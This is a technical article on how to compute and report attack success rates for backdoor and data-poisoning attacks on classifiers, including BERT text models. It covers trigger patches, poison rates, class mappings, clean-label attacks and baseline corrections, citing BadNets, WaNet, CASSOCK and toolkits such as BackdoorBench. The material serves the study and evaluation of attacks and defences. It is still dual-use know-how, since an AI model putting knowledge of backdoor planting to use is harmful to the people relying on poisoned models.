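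*Poisoning Attacks*, a tutorial for SecML-Torch, a Python library of attacks on machine learning, includes images of the target class when it computes ASR. It plants a backdoor in a small digit classifier, using a white 4-by-4 patch in the corner of the image as the trigger and the digit 1 as the target class. (The code sets the share of training images with the patch to 20%, though the accompanying text gives 10%.) It then adds the patch to all of the first 1,000 MNIST test images, including the 126 ones, and reports an ASR of 43%, which means the model labelled 430 images "1". If those include all 126 ones, the other 304 successes came from 874 eligible images, and the true ASR is 34.8%. If they include none of the ones, the true ASR is 49.2%. The lower figure is more plausible because a second model, which the tutorial trains on the same backdoored images, labels all of the ones correctly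 without the patch, and the patch should only push them further towards that label.

### Unbalanced test sets

The error depends on the target class's share of the test set, which equals one divided by the number of classes only if the classes are equally large. In the 1,000 MNIST images of the SecML-Torch tutorial, 126 are ones and 85 are zeros. If the attack had failed completely and $r$ were 0.95, leaving the target class in would give an ASR of 12.0% with 1 as the target and 8.1% with 0 as the target. A reader might conclude that the digit 1 is easier to attack, but the difference comes only from how many images of each digit are in the sample.

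The error varies more on GTSRB, a German traffic-sign dataset used in many backdoor papers, because its classes differ in size. It has 12,630 test images in 43 classes, an average of 294 per class. A failed attack would have a false ASR of 2.2% for a target class of average size, 0.5% for one with 60 test images, and 5.6% for one with 750. A paper that averaged ASR over several target classes without excluding the target class's images each time would mix errors of different sizes.

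Leaving target-class examples in the test set is most misleading for filters. Attackers of spam, malware or hate-speech filters want harmful content to be classified as harmless, so the target is the harmless class, which is often the larger one in realistic data. For example, *BITE* uses "clean" as the target class on a two-class hate-speech dataset. If 90% of the posts in such a test set were clean, leaving them in would give an attack that did nothing a reported ASR of 85.5%, which is high enough to look like a working attack. On a balanced two-class test set, a failed attack would have a reported ASR of 47.5%, which is low enough to look suspicious.

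Excluding target-class inputs solves this problem but leaves fewer inputs to measure on. If the target class again makes up 90% of the data, a test set of 2,000 posts contains only 200 eligible ones, and an ASR of 90% would have a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. Papers should therefore report the number of eligible inputs with the ASR, particularly for filters.

### What papers and toolkits count

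Some definitions of ASR exclude test inputs that belong to the target class. Gupta and colleagues define ASR as the percentage of "non-target-label test instances" that the model assigns to the target label after poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues likewise count only test inputs "from non-target classes".

Chen and colleagues define ASR as the percentage of backdoor instances that the model classifies as the target label, without excluding any inputs. In the same list of metrics, they define a second rate for triggers that merely resemble the real one, such as a different pair of glasses, and exclude inputs whose true label is the target. Including those inputs in ASR makes almost no difference for their data, because the test set has 10 photographs of each of 1,283 people and the target person accounts for only 0.08% of it. If the same definition were used for a two-class problem, a reader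 could not interpret any rate much below 95%.

*TROJANZOO* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces a platform for comparing attacks and defences, and defines ASR as the number of successful trials divided by the number of total trials, without defining either term further. The paper does not make clear whether inputs already in the target class count. It describes the attacker's goal as having each triggered input "misclassified" to the target class, which suggests leaving them out, since a triggered image of a cat labelled "cat" is not misclassified. But it then averages over every input in a reference set, with no exception for the target class. Anyone who relies on the platform should look at how its code builds the triggered test set.

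BackdoorBench's tutorial builds the triggered test set in the same way as the poisoned training set, then keeps only the images flagged for poisoning, noting that "we do not want target class in bd_test" (the triggered test set). A user who writes a new attack has to include this step, because the dataset class leaves unflagged images unchanged and returns them with their true label. Without the step, cats would enter the triggered test set with no trigger and the label "cat". Code that counts how often the prediction matches the stored label would then count every correctly classified cat as a successful attack. The reported rate would follow the formula above, with $r$ equal to the clean accuracy on the target class.

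The same class stores the attacker's label, the true label and the position in the original dataset for each triggered image. With both labels stored, one run of the model is enough to compute both the ASR and the recovered accuracy, which is the share of triggered images that the model labels with their true class. The evaluator can use the position to match each triggered image with its clean original, which is necessary for computing some of the other denominators below.

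BackdoorBox, a toolbox of attacks and defences developed mainly at Tsinghua University, has a metric called "ASR_NoTarget". The name suggests that it leaves out target-class inputs, although the README does not define it. The README uses it in an example of ShrinkPad, a defence that shrinks the image and pads it back to size so that a trigger in the corner changes position. Leaving out the target class matters most when testing a defence, because even if ShrinkPad removed the backdoor entirely on CIFAR-10, a rate that included the target class would still be close to 10%.

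If a toolkit's documentation doesn't make clear whether its ASR calculation excludes test inputs from the target class, a user can check by computing the ASR with the inputs' true labels in place of the model's predictions. These are the predictions of a perfect classifier, which the trigger never fools, so the ASR should be 0%. If it instead equals the target class's share of the test set, which is 10% on CIFAR-10, the calculation includes the target class.

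A similar check can sometimes show that a published ASR includes target-class inputs. Wu and colleagues point out that ASR and recovered accuracy can add up to at most 100%. This holds if the true class and the target class always differ, because then no prediction can match both. If the target class is "cat", a triggered cat classified as "cat" counts toward both numbers. A model that classified every triggered CIFAR-10 image correctly would have a recovered accuracy of 100% and, with the cats left in, an ASR of 10%. A sum above 100% is therefore a sign that the evaluator included target-class inputs or computed the two numbers on different inputs. A sum below 100% does not rule out the mistake, since the model may put many triggered inputs into a third class.

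### Clean-label attacks

The attack success rate excludes target-class test inputs even for a clean-label attack, where the poisoned training examples all come from the target class. The attacker does not change any labels, so to link the trigger with "cat" he has to put it on pictures of cats. Gupta and colleagues poison 1% of the 6,920 training sentences in SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. Their target class is "positive", so all of the roughly 69 poisoned sentences are positive reviews.

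At test time the attacker still wants to change the model's prediction, so he needs inputs from outside the target class. For SST-2, these are negative reviews, even though he poisoned no negative reviews in training. ASR measures whether the model relies on the trigger heavily enough to override the negative words around it.

Shejwalkar and colleagues explain how this link can form when most of the training images are unlabelled. In the semi-supervised methods they attack, the network assigns labels to unlabelled images and trains on those labels when it is confident in them. The attacker adds the trigger to a few unlabelled images of the target class. Once the network classifies these images correctly, it trains on them as examples of that class. The network comes to depend on the trigger because it is simpler than the features of a real cat.

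Leaving the target class in the test set would be particularly misleading here. The model saw triggered cats labelled "cat" in training, so it will probably recognise nearly all triggered cats in the test set, and $r$ in the formula will be close to 1, even if the trigger has no effect on dogs. Building the test set with the code that selects images for poisoning is a worse mistake. In a clean-label attack this code picks only target-class images, so the triggered test set would consist entirely of cats, and the "ASR" would be $r$ itself, close to 100%.

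Low success rates, where the error is largest, are also more common among these attacks. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues observed in 2025 that early clean-label attacks, which add the trigger to randomly chosen images, need a high poison rate to reach a high ASR. Shejwalkar and colleagues report an ASR of 0% for DeHiB, an earlier attack on semi-supervised learning, although it used 20 times as much poison as their own attack. If the target class had been included, a result of 0% on a ten-class dataset would have become 9% or 10%, and DeHiB would have looked like a weak attack that might improve with more poison.

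### Counting only inputs that the model classified correctly

Another possible denominator is the number of eligible inputs that the model labels correctly without the trigger. The argument for it is that an attack should change a correct label to the attacker's label. If the model already mistakes a dog for a cat, there is no correct label to change.

In the CIFAR-10 example, the model assigned 8,500 of 9,000 triggered images to the target class, an ASR of 94.4%. Suppose it had classified 8,400 of those images correctly without the trigger, and the trigger sent 8,000 of these to the target class. The stricter rate is then 8,000/8,400, or 95.2%. It is higher than the ASR because only 500 (83%) of the 600 images that the model had already misclassified ended up in the target class. If all 600 had ended up there and the total were still 8,500, the other 7,900 would have come from the 8,400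 correctly classified images, and the stricter rate would be lower than the ASR, at 94.0%.

Excluding inputs that the model misclassifies without the trigger makes little difference when the model is accurate, since few inputs drop out. It matters more on difficult tasks. Wu and colleagues trained several networks on unpoisoned Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 10,000 test images. PreAct-ResNet18 classified 57.81% of the test images correctly, and VGG19-BN classified 44.94% correctly. If backdoored versions had similar accuracy, the denominator would contain about 5,750 non-target images for PreAct-ResNet18 and about 4,470 for VGG19-BN. The two sets would also differ, each containing mostly the images that are easier for that network. A gap in ASR between the two networks could reflect the choice of images as much as the strength of the backdoor.

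The same difficulty arises when a defence damages the model. If clean accuracy on the eligible CIFAR-10 inputs falls from 93% to 60%, the stricter rate's denominator falls from 8,370 images to 5,400, so the rates before and after the defence describe different sets of images. The denominator of all eligible inputs stays at 9,000, which makes it the better default for comparisons. The stricter rate is worth adding when the question is how often the trigger overturns a correct answer.

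To get a fixed set of inputs with correct starting answers, an evaluator can test every backdoored model on the inputs that the reference clean model classifies correctly without the trigger. This comes closer to the attacker's goal as *BadNets* defines it, but measuring how the reference clean model reacts to the trigger still requires the baseline success rate. The evaluator should report the number of inputs in whichever denominator they use.

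### Requiring a confident answer

So far a success has meant that the target class received the highest probability, however narrowly. The 0.85 threshold that Chen and colleagues use sets a higher bar, and they count any less certain answer as "not sure". With a threshold $c$ and with $P_t(x)$ as the probability that the model gives to the target class, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{ASR}_c = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E} \mathbb{1}[f(T(x_i)) = t \ \text{ and } \ P_t(T(x_i)) > c]$$

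This rate cannot exceed the ordinary ASR. If 7,900 of the 8,500 successes on CIFAR-10 had a probability above 0.85, the ASR would fall from 94.4% to 87.8%. Chen and colleagues apply the same threshold to accuracy on ordinary photographs, so a correct prediction with too low a probability also counts as an error. If an evaluator applies the threshold to only one of the two metrics, the results are for two different systems.

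They don't apply the threshold when measuring the rate with the wrong pair of glasses, which should be 0%, and instead count every prediction of the target person, however uncertain. Both choices are cautious for researchers who claim that an attack works, because they make it look worse. Using the threshold lowers the success rate, and leaving it out raises the rate of accidental successes.

A confidence threshold that makes the evaluation of an attack more cautious can exaggerate the success of a defence. If a defence leaves the model's labels for all triggered images unchanged but lowers the probability of the target class to 0.80, the ASR with a threshold of 0.85 falls to 0%, although software that takes the most probable label would still return the attacker's answer every time. The metric should use the same threshold as the deployed system, or none if the system has none.

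Pang and colleagues report confidence separately from the ASR, as the average probability of the target class over the successful triggered inputs. This preserves information that a threshold discards, but the average covers only successes. An attack that succeeded on 9 of 9,000 images, each with a probability of 0.99, would have an average confidence of 0.99 and an ASR of 0.1%. Leaving target-class inputs in the test set also distorts the average. After a defence removes the backdoor, most of the remaining "successes" are target-class images that the model correctly classifies with high confidence, so the average can stay high.

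## Scoring attacks with several target classes or chosen source classes

In an all-to-one attack, the same label counts as a success for every triggered input. In an all-to-all attack, the successful label depends on the input's true class, and in a source-specific attack, the trigger is not supposed to change predictions for most classes. Both need a change to the ASR formula, and neither score means the same as an all-to-one score.

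### Replacing the target class with a mapping

Let $G$ be a function that takes a true class and returns the label the attacker wants for triggered inputs of that class. The attack succeeds on an input if the model outputs $G(y_i)$, and an input is eligible if that label differs from its true class:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E} \mathbb{1}[f(T(x_i)) = G(y_i)], \qquad E = \{\,i : G(y_i) \neq y_i\,\}$$

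An all-to-one attack is the special case where $G$ returns $t$ for every class. Only the target class then maps to itself, so the formula excludes only that class.

The usual all-to-all mapping is cyclic. With the $K$ classes numbered 0 to $K-1$, it is $G(y) = (y+1) \bmod K$, so the last class maps to 0. On CIFAR-10, the target label is deer for a triggered cat image and airplane for a triggered truck image. No class maps to itself, so all 10,000 test images are eligible.

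Some attacks fall between these two cases. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that divide the classes into X groups and give each group one target. For these, the evaluator has to check the mapping class by class. One of the paper's CIFAR-10 mappings with two targets sends cats, dogs and frogs to "truck" and the other seven classes to "dog". No class is mapped to itself, so every test image is eligible. An evaluator who removed all images of the two target classes would discard 2,000 valid test images.

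A random mapping can assign a class its own label. If each of ten classes independently gets a label drawn from all ten, one class on average keeps its own label, and the chance that none does is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. Suppose two CIFAR-10 classes map to themselves and the model still recognises 95% of their triggered images. If the evaluator counts those images in the ASR, an attack that never works will have an ASR of 19%.

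A poisoned sample also has to be classified into its own intended target class to count as a success. Wang and colleagues describe ASR as the share of poisoned samples misclassified "into the target classes", which could mean any of them. In an all-to-all attack every label is a target, so under that reading a model with no backdoor would score 100%. Their own all-to-all scores are far lower, so they must have counted only the intended target for each sample.

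The evaluator should save the mapping used to poison the training data and score the test with it. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, plant ten triggers in one model and test three ways of choosing target labels. They describe one of these, "All2Random", as a random draw from all $K$ classes. If they had drawn a new label for every image, no model could have matched more than about 10% of the labels on CIFAR-10. They report an average ASR of 86.40%, so the draw must have been fixed in some way, probably as one target per trigger.

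### Why all-to-all attacks have lower scores

In an all-to-all attack, which might turn a triggered 3 into a 4, the network has to detect the trigger and also recognise the digit, while an all-to-one attack only requires it to detect the trigger. Gu and colleagues picture the all-to-all attack as two copies of the digit network side by side, with the second copy's output labels shifted by one and a trigger detector choosing between them. If the detector were perfect, the second copy would misclassify exactly the same digits as the first, and the ASR would equal the clean accuracy. Clean accuracy is therefore a rough ceiling for the ASR of an all-to-all attack.

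BadNets comes close to the ceiling set by clean accuracy in its MNIST results. The paper reports the error on triggered images, measured against the attacker's labels, so the ASR is 100% minus the error. For the all-to-all attack, the average error was 0.56%, which is an ASR of 99.44%. The network's clean error was 0.48%, so the ceiling was 99.52%. The digit 9 had the highest error on both clean and triggered images, at 0.99% for each.

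The ceiling does not apply when there is only one source and one target. Gu and colleagues also trained a network for each of the 90 pairs of source and target digits, and the error on triggered images was at most 0.09%, in the attack that turns 1 into 5. The standard MNIST test set has 1,135 ones, so if they used that set, 0.09% is a single image. These networks only have to pick out triggered images of one digit, rather than tell ten digits apart before they answer.

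MNIST is so easy that the ceiling hardly matters. Two later attacks give a better test because they were run on harder datasets. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each image. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) introduces a warping attack. In both papers, Nguyen and Tran poisoned about 10% of the training images and trained separate all-to-one and all-to-all models. The last column of the table is the all-to-all ASR divided by the same model's clean accuracy. Neither paper reports this ratio, but it can be computed from their figures.

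| Attack and dataset | All-to-one ASR | All-to-all ASR | Clean accuracy of all-to-all model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-Aware, MNIST | 99.54% | 98.47% | 99.46% | 99.0% |
| Input-Aware, CIFAR-10 | 99.32% | 93.16% | 94.49% | 98.6% |
| Input-Aware, GTSRB | 99.84% | 98.13% | 98.93% | 99.2% |
| WaNet, MNIST | 99.86% | 95.90% | 99.44% | 96.4% |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.55% | 93.36% | 94.43% | 98.9% |
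| WaNet, GTSRB | 98.78% | 98.31% | 99.39% | 98.9% |
| WaNet, CelebA | 99.33% | 78.58% | 78.73% | 99.8% |

In every row, the ASR is 0.15 to 3.5 points below the clean accuracy. WaNet's lowest ASR, 78.58%, is for CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs. Nguyen and Tran made eight classes out of three yes-or-no attributes (heavy makeup, mouth slightly open, smiling), and their network classifies only 78.73% of the clean photographs correctly. CelebA therefore has the highest ratio of ASR to clean accuracy in the table, and almost all of the ASR's shortfall from 100% comes from the difficulty of the classification task.

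WaNet has its lowest ratio on MNIST, probably because of how Nguyen and Tran train the model. They also show it randomly warped images with correct labels, so that it learns to react only to the attacker's warp. On MNIST, the all-to-all model labelled only 94.34% of randomly warped digits correctly, against 99.44% of clean ones, so it may have had trouble telling the two kinds of warp apart.

Nguyen and Tran tested the ceiling more directly in the Input-Aware paper by blurring the CIFAR-10 test images, which makes them harder to recognise. With a light blur, the clean accuracy of the all-to-all model fell from 94.49% to 68.37%, and its ASR fell from 93.16% to 66.63%. With a heavier blur, they fell to 34.76% and 35.29%. The clean accuracy of the all-to-one model fell by about as much (to 35.24% with the heavier blur), but its ASR stayed above 99%. Destroying the trigger should have hurt the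 all-to-one attack as well, so it is more likely that the trigger survived and the all-to-all attack failed because the model could no longer recognise the images.

With the heavier blur, the ASR was half a point above the clean accuracy, so the ceiling is only rough. A model can happen to misclassify a triggered image as the attacker's label. For example, it may fail to respond to the trigger on a cat and mistake the cat for a deer, which is the label the cyclic mapping assigns to cats.

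### The ceiling for grouped mappings

When several classes share a target, some mistakes cost the attacker nothing. With the mapping that sends cats, dogs and frogs to "truck", a network that takes a triggered cat for a dog will still answer "truck". What matters is whether it puts the image in the right group. An evaluator can estimate the ceiling from the model's labels for the clean versions of the eligible images:

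$$\mathrm{ceiling}(G) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E} \mathbb{1}[G(f(x_i)) = G(y_i)]$$

The ceiling on attack success rate is the clean accuracy for the cyclic all-to-all mapping and 100% for an all-to-one attack. Grouped mappings fall in between, with a higher ceiling if the attacker groups classes that the network tends to confuse.

The ceiling doesn't explain every low ASR. Wang and colleagues poisoned 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training images and measured an ASR of 87.8% with one target class, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten. Their clean network had an accuracy of 91.7%, and the models they attacked with their own mappings stayed within half a point of that, so the ceiling would allow more than twice the ASR they measured with ten target classes.

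The more likely cause is that the network has more to learn from the same amount of poison. A rate of 0.2% is 100 images out of 50,000. With one target class, all 100 images teach the network the same rule. With ten targets, there are ten rules and only about ten images for each. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* has a more extreme case. When each of its ten triggers had only about ten poisoned images, or one per class, the average ASR was 33.25% for the all-to-one attack and 2.97% for the all-to-all attack. (The triggers share a model and may interfere with each other, so these figures are not a clean comparison of the two kinds of attack.)

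The ratio separates the two causes. WaNet on CelebA has a ratio of 99.8%, so the backdoor works almost as well as the classifier's accuracy allows, while the ten-target attack of Wang and colleagues has a ratio of about 48%, so the network has learned the backdoor only in part. The ratio should accompany the ASR, not replace it, because an attacker who uses WaNet on a face photograph still fails about one time in five. The ratio can also be high for a useless model. It is 101.5% for the heavily blurred CIFAR-10 images, though the attack works on only about a third of them.

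An evaluator who has the model's predictions can improve on the ratio by using the stricter rate, which counts only images that the model classifies correctly without the trigger. For all-to-all attacks, this rate directly measures how often the trigger shifts those correct predictions.

### Source-specific attacks need two rates

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *CASSOCK*, use two numbers to score a source-specific attack. ASR is the share of triggered inputs from the source classes that the model assigns to the target class, and the false positive rate is the share of triggered inputs from the other classes that it assigns to the target class. If $S$ is the set of source classes, then

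$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\#\{i : y_i \in S,\ f(T(x_i)) = t\}}{\#\{i : y_i \in S\}}, \qquad \mathrm{FPR} = \frac{\#\{i : y_i \notin S \cup \{t\},\ f(T(x_i)) = t\}}{\#\{i : y_i \notin S \cup \{t\}\}}$$

where $\#$ means "the number of". The second formula leaves out the target class, as the all-to-one formula does. The definition in *CASSOCK* says only "non-source classes", which would include the target. With one source class on CIFAR-10, that would give even a perfect attack a false positive rate of about 10.6%, assuming the model recognises 95% of triggered target-class images. The paper reports rates as low as 1.5%, so its evaluation must have excluded the target class.

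Here, "false positive rate" measures a fault in the attack, but in papers on defences it means the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags as triggered.

To make the trigger work only on images from the source class, the attacker adds "cover samples" to the training data, which are images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. In the baseline attack, poisoned images and cover samples use the same small square as the trigger. One version of CASSOCK makes the square faint in the poisoned images and solid in the cover samples, then uses the solid square at test time. On CIFAR-10, this raised the ASR from 92.84% to 95.28% and cut the false positive rate from 13.7% to 1.5%.

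An evaluator who used the all-to-one formula would see the opposite. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in the source class and 8,000 in the eight classes that are neither source nor target. The last column of the table pools these 9,000 images.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | ASR on source class | False positive rate | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline source-specific attack | 92.84% | 13.7% | 22.5% |
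| CASSOCK with varied transparency | 95.28% | 1.5% | 11.9% |
| Perfect source-specific attack | 100% | 0% | 11.1% |
| Perfect all-to-one attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The better attack's pooled rate is about half the baseline's, and a perfect source-specific attack would look like a failure by that measure. The ASR on the source class, by contrast, is 100% for both a perfect source-specific attack and an ordinary all-to-one backdoor, so only the false positive rate distinguishes them.

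In the *BadNets* road-sign attack, the network classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, depending on the trigger. *BadNets* gives no figures for triggered warning signs, so a reader cannot tell whether the yellow square trigger makes the network classify those as speed-limit signs too.

The false positive rate is an average over classes and can hide a problem in one of them. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 13.7% could mean that the trigger works on about one in seven images in each of the eight classes other than the source and target. It could also mean that the trigger works on every image of one of these classes and on 1.4% of the images in the other seven. In the second case, the attack has an unintended second source class.

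A single source class also leaves few test inputs. With 1,000 images, an ASR of 92.84% has a standard error of 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 points for 9,000 images. On GTSRB, a class with 60 test images would give a standard error of 2.8 points at an ASR of 95%. The *CASSOCK* evaluation used 2,000 poisoned samples, with one source class for each attack. CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 test images per class, so the 2,000 must include repeated images, training images or images from several runs. Evaluators should report how many different held-out images they used to compute the ASR.

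### Averaging over classes

For any mapping $G$, the evaluator can compute an ASR for each true class $c$, which is the share of its triggered images that the model labels $G(c)$. The overall ASR can then either pool all eligible images, as the formulas above do, which gives large classes more weight, or average the class rates, which gives every class the same weight. The two agree on CIFAR-10 because its classes are of equal size. But if a traffic-sign dataset had one class with 750 images and an ASR of 99%, and another with 60 images and an ASR of 50%, the pooled rate for the two would be 95.4% and the average of the class rates would be 74.5%.

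The pooled success rate is the better guide if triggered inputs will arrive in the same class proportions as the test set. If an attacker can choose which sign to tamper with, the per-class rates matter more, and the lowest one shows where the backdoor is least reliable. In either case, the write-up should name the scoring method used.

An average over triggers can mislead in the same way. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* reports an average ASR of 86.40% for random targets across ten triggers. Eight of them have an ASR between 88.74% and 99.73%, and the other two have 51.61% and 41.76%. The trigger with 41.76% is an altered copy of the one with 51.61%, so the model may have confused them. If it did and their targets differed, a higher ASR for one would have meant a lower ASR for the other.

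### Averaging over targets and mappings

A result for one target class may not hold for another, since some classes are easier to reach. To measure an all-to-one attack in general, an evaluator has to train a separate model for each target and average the ASRs. With $K$ classes, a source-specific attack needs $K(K-1)$ models, one for each pair of source and target. Gu and colleagues could test all 90 pairs on MNIST because the network is small. CIFAR-100 has 9,900 pairs, so an evaluator has to sample. The *CASSOCK* figures are averages over six runs with randomly chosen source and target classes. The table gives only the means, so a reader cannot tell whether the attack worked about equally well on all six pairs or badly on one of them.

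All-to-all attacks have the same problem, though it is less obvious. The cyclic mapping depends on the order in which the classes are listed, and CIFAR-10 has about 1.3 million other ways to give each class a different label from its own without using a label twice. Wang and colleagues used a separate network to measure how similar the classes look, grouped similar classes, and gave each group a target that looked as different from it as possible. On CIFAR-100, this raised the ASR by an average of 25.8% over random mappings with ten targets, and by an average of 5.7% over cyclic mappings with a hundred.

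To test the idea behind the grouping, they drew 200 random mappings with two targets on CIFAR-10 and trained a model on each, with 0.5% poison. Mappings that grouped similar classes tended to have a higher ASR (correlation 0.51). ASR therefore varies between mappings, even with the same trigger, dataset and poison rate. A paper that compares two triggers should use the same mappings for both, preferably several.

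Some backdoors let the evaluator average over targets without training more models. In an ordinary all-to-all attack, the attacker can still send a given cat to only one label. Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, train a trigger generator that takes an image and any label $c$ and produces a trigger meant to make the model answer $c$. They score each test image against every label except its true one:

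$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N(K-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \sum_{c \neq y_i} \mathbb{1}[f(T(c, x_i)) = c]$$

Testing each CIFAR-10 test image with all nine incorrect classes as targets gives 90,000 attempts. Clean accuracy does not limit ASR here, because the trigger specifies the target class and the network need not recognise the image first. Doan and colleagues report an ASR of 100% in several experiments.

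The 90,000 attempts are not independent, since an image that resists one trigger may well resist the others. Using 90,000 as the sample size in the standard error formula would therefore make the result look more precise than it is. It is safer to compute each image's share of successful attempts and divide the standard deviation of those 10,000 shares by $\sqrt{10{,}000}$. Grouping the same attempts by label $c$ also gives an ASR for each target class and shows whether the attacker can reach all of them.

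## Checking how much of the success rate is due to the backdoor

The attack success rate (ASR) counts every triggered input that the model assigns to the target class, but a model without a backdoor also assigns some triggered inputs to that class. This can happen for three reasons.

- The model confuses similar classes, such as dogs and cats.
- The trigger hides or distorts the object. A sticker covers part of a road sign, or a rewritten sentence loses the words that carried its meaning.
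- The trigger makes the input resemble the target class. If the target person in a face-recognition system wears glasses in most photographs, anyone who puts on glasses will look a little more like him.

Rewording a text can also change its correct label to the attacker's target label. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, found examples of this in an attack that rewrites film reviews in the style of poetry, such as "this is the great work of polanski".

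An evaluator can separate these effects from the backdoor by testing a clean model on the triggered inputs, and by testing the backdoored model on inputs with the wrong trigger and on inputs with no trigger.

### Running the triggered inputs through a clean model

The baseline success rate is the ASR of the reference clean model $f_{ref}$. This model has to label the same triggered inputs as the backdoored one, with the same inputs excluded, so the baseline is

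$$b = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E} \mathbb{1}[f_{ref}(T(x_i)) = t]$$

*Space Over Statistic* calls this rate the "clean-label floor", though the term is unrelated to clean-label attacks. The paper argues that success rates for different class pairs are not comparable without the floor, because it is 0.061 for dog to cat and 0.001 for truck to deer. With 1,000 test images, the standard error of the dog-to-cat floor is about 0.8 percentage points.

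The baseline can be far higher than 6%. In their masked-image study, Shen, He and colleagues attacked networks that learn from unlabelled images by filling in hidden patches before they learn to classify. In one attack, they put a small coloured square on some unlabelled images of the target class. The poisoned network had an ASR of 53.04% on CIFAR-10, but the clean network had a baseline of 50.21%, so the poisoning added only 2.83 points. On a second kind of network, the same attack had an ASR of 26.58%, below the baseline of 28.29%.

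With nine copies of the square on each image, the ASR rose to 98.89%. The baseline also rose, to 57.04%, which means the clean network classified more than half of the triggered images as the target class. The baseline depends on the trigger as well as the dataset. On CIFAR-10, it was 34.75% for a plain white square and between 53.78% and 57.61% for three coloured patterns.

Some of the study's other baselines are hard to interpret. For two attacks on one of the networks, the baseline is exactly 10.00% on CIFAR-10 and 1.00% on CIFAR-100, which is one class's share of each test set. A count that wrongly included target-class images would give roughly these figures for a harmless trigger. But to produce the exact figures, the clean network would probably have had to recognise all 100 target-class images on CIFAR-100, where its clean accuracy was 68.30%, and put no other image in that class.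 Alternatively, the network may have given every triggered image the same label, which the evaluators then compared with the true classes. A reader should not subtract such a baseline from the success rate without knowing how it arose.

### Subtracting the baseline or rescaling by the room left

There are two simple ways to correct an ASR for the baseline. Suppose a dog-to-cat attack has an ASR of 0.90 and the baseline is 0.061. Subtraction gives

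$$\mathrm{ASR} - b = 0.90 - 0.061 = 0.839$$

Rescaling divides this difference by the share of inputs that the clean model did not already send to the target class:

$$\frac{\mathrm{ASR} - b}{1 - b} = \frac{0.839}{0.939} = 0.894$$

Subtracting the clean model's success rate from the backdoored model's measures how much the attacker gained by poisoning the model. Out of 1,000 dog images with the trigger, a clean model would classify 61 as cats and the backdoored model classifies 900, a net gain of 839.

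Rescaling estimates how often the backdoor works. Suppose it fires on a share $h$ of the inputs, and whether it fires on an input has nothing to do with how the clean model would label that input. Every input on which it fires goes to the target class, and of the remaining share $1-h$, a fraction $b$ goes there by mistake. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = h + (1-h)\,b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - b}{1 - b}$$

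Rescaling is better than subtraction for comparing class pairs with different baselines. A perfect backdoor has an ASR of 1 on any pair, and its score stays 1 after rescaling. After subtraction, it would score 0.939 for dog to cat and 0.999 for truck to deer, so the dog-to-cat attack would look worse only because the clean model's baseline is higher for that pair.

Rescaling relies on an assumption about where the backdoor fires, and it gives the wrong $h$ if the backdoor fires mostly on dogs that already look like cats. It also magnifies noise when the baseline is high. A baseline of 90% on 1,000 inputs leaves only 100 inputs, so a chance difference of ten inputs between the two models shifts the rescaled rate by ten points and the subtracted rate by one.

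An evaluator with both models' saved predictions can avoid the assumption by counting the triggered inputs that the backdoored model assigns to the target class and the clean model does not. In the example, this count is between 839, if all 61 of the clean model's mistakes are among the 900 successes, and 900, if none are. This count also most closely matches the attacker's goal in *BadNets*, which requires the backdoored network to give a label that an honest network would not have given.

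Whichever correction the write-up uses, it should also report the raw ASR and the baseline. Readers can compute either correction from those two numbers, but can't recover them from a corrected rate alone.

### Text triggers that work without a backdoor

The two corrections differ most for attacks that rewrite the whole input. Shen, Jiang and colleagues tested three kinds of text trigger on models trained with and without poisoned data. One rewrites a sentence in a given style, such as poetry, another gives it a particular grammatical structure, and the third inserts fixed words. They recommend the attack success rate difference (ASRD), which is the absolute value of the difference above. The table gives some of their results for BERT (a pre-trained language model) and LSTM (an older network design). SST-2 contains film reviews, and the other datasets contain hateful or offensive posts. The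 last two columns are computed from the two success rates.

| Trigger | Dataset and model | Baseline | ASR | Subtraction (points) | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry style | Hate speech, BERT | 88.55% | 90.04% | 1.49 | 13.0% |
| Poetry style | SST-2, BERT | 79.45% | 93.35% | 13.90 | 67.6% |
| Sentence structure | SST-2, LSTM | 47.59% | 93.08% | 45.49 | 86.8% |
| Sentence structure | SST-2, BERT | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 | 97.6% |
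| Sentence structure | OLID, BERT | 3.76% | 99.19% | 95.43 | 99.2% |
| Inserted words | SST-2, BERT | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 | 100% |

All six attacks have an ASR of at least 90%, but they differ greatly in how much of it is due to poisoning. Poisoning adds almost nothing to the poetry attack on hate speech, and accounts for nearly all the success of the inserted words. Shen, Jiang and colleagues consider an attack's strength significantly overestimated when the baseline is more than a quarter of the ASR. Both sentence-structure attacks on SST-2 meet this condition, though only just with BERT.

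The choice of correction matters for the poetry attack on SST-2. By subtraction, the backdoor adds 14 points, and an attacker could have had most of the success by rewriting the reviews without poisoning anything. By rescaling, the backdoor works on about two thirds of the reviews that rewriting alone does not flip, so the model has learned it fairly well. Subtraction helps in deciding whether poisoning is worth the attacker's trouble, and rescaling helps in deciding whether the model contains a backdoor.

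Shen, Jiang and colleagues attribute the high baselines to two groups of rewritten sentences, those unlike anything in the training data and those whose true label changed in the rewriting. A test of text predictability put 21.1% of the poetry-style SST-2 reviews in the first group, far too few to explain a baseline of 79%. They give examples of the second group but no count, so much of the baseline remains unexplained.

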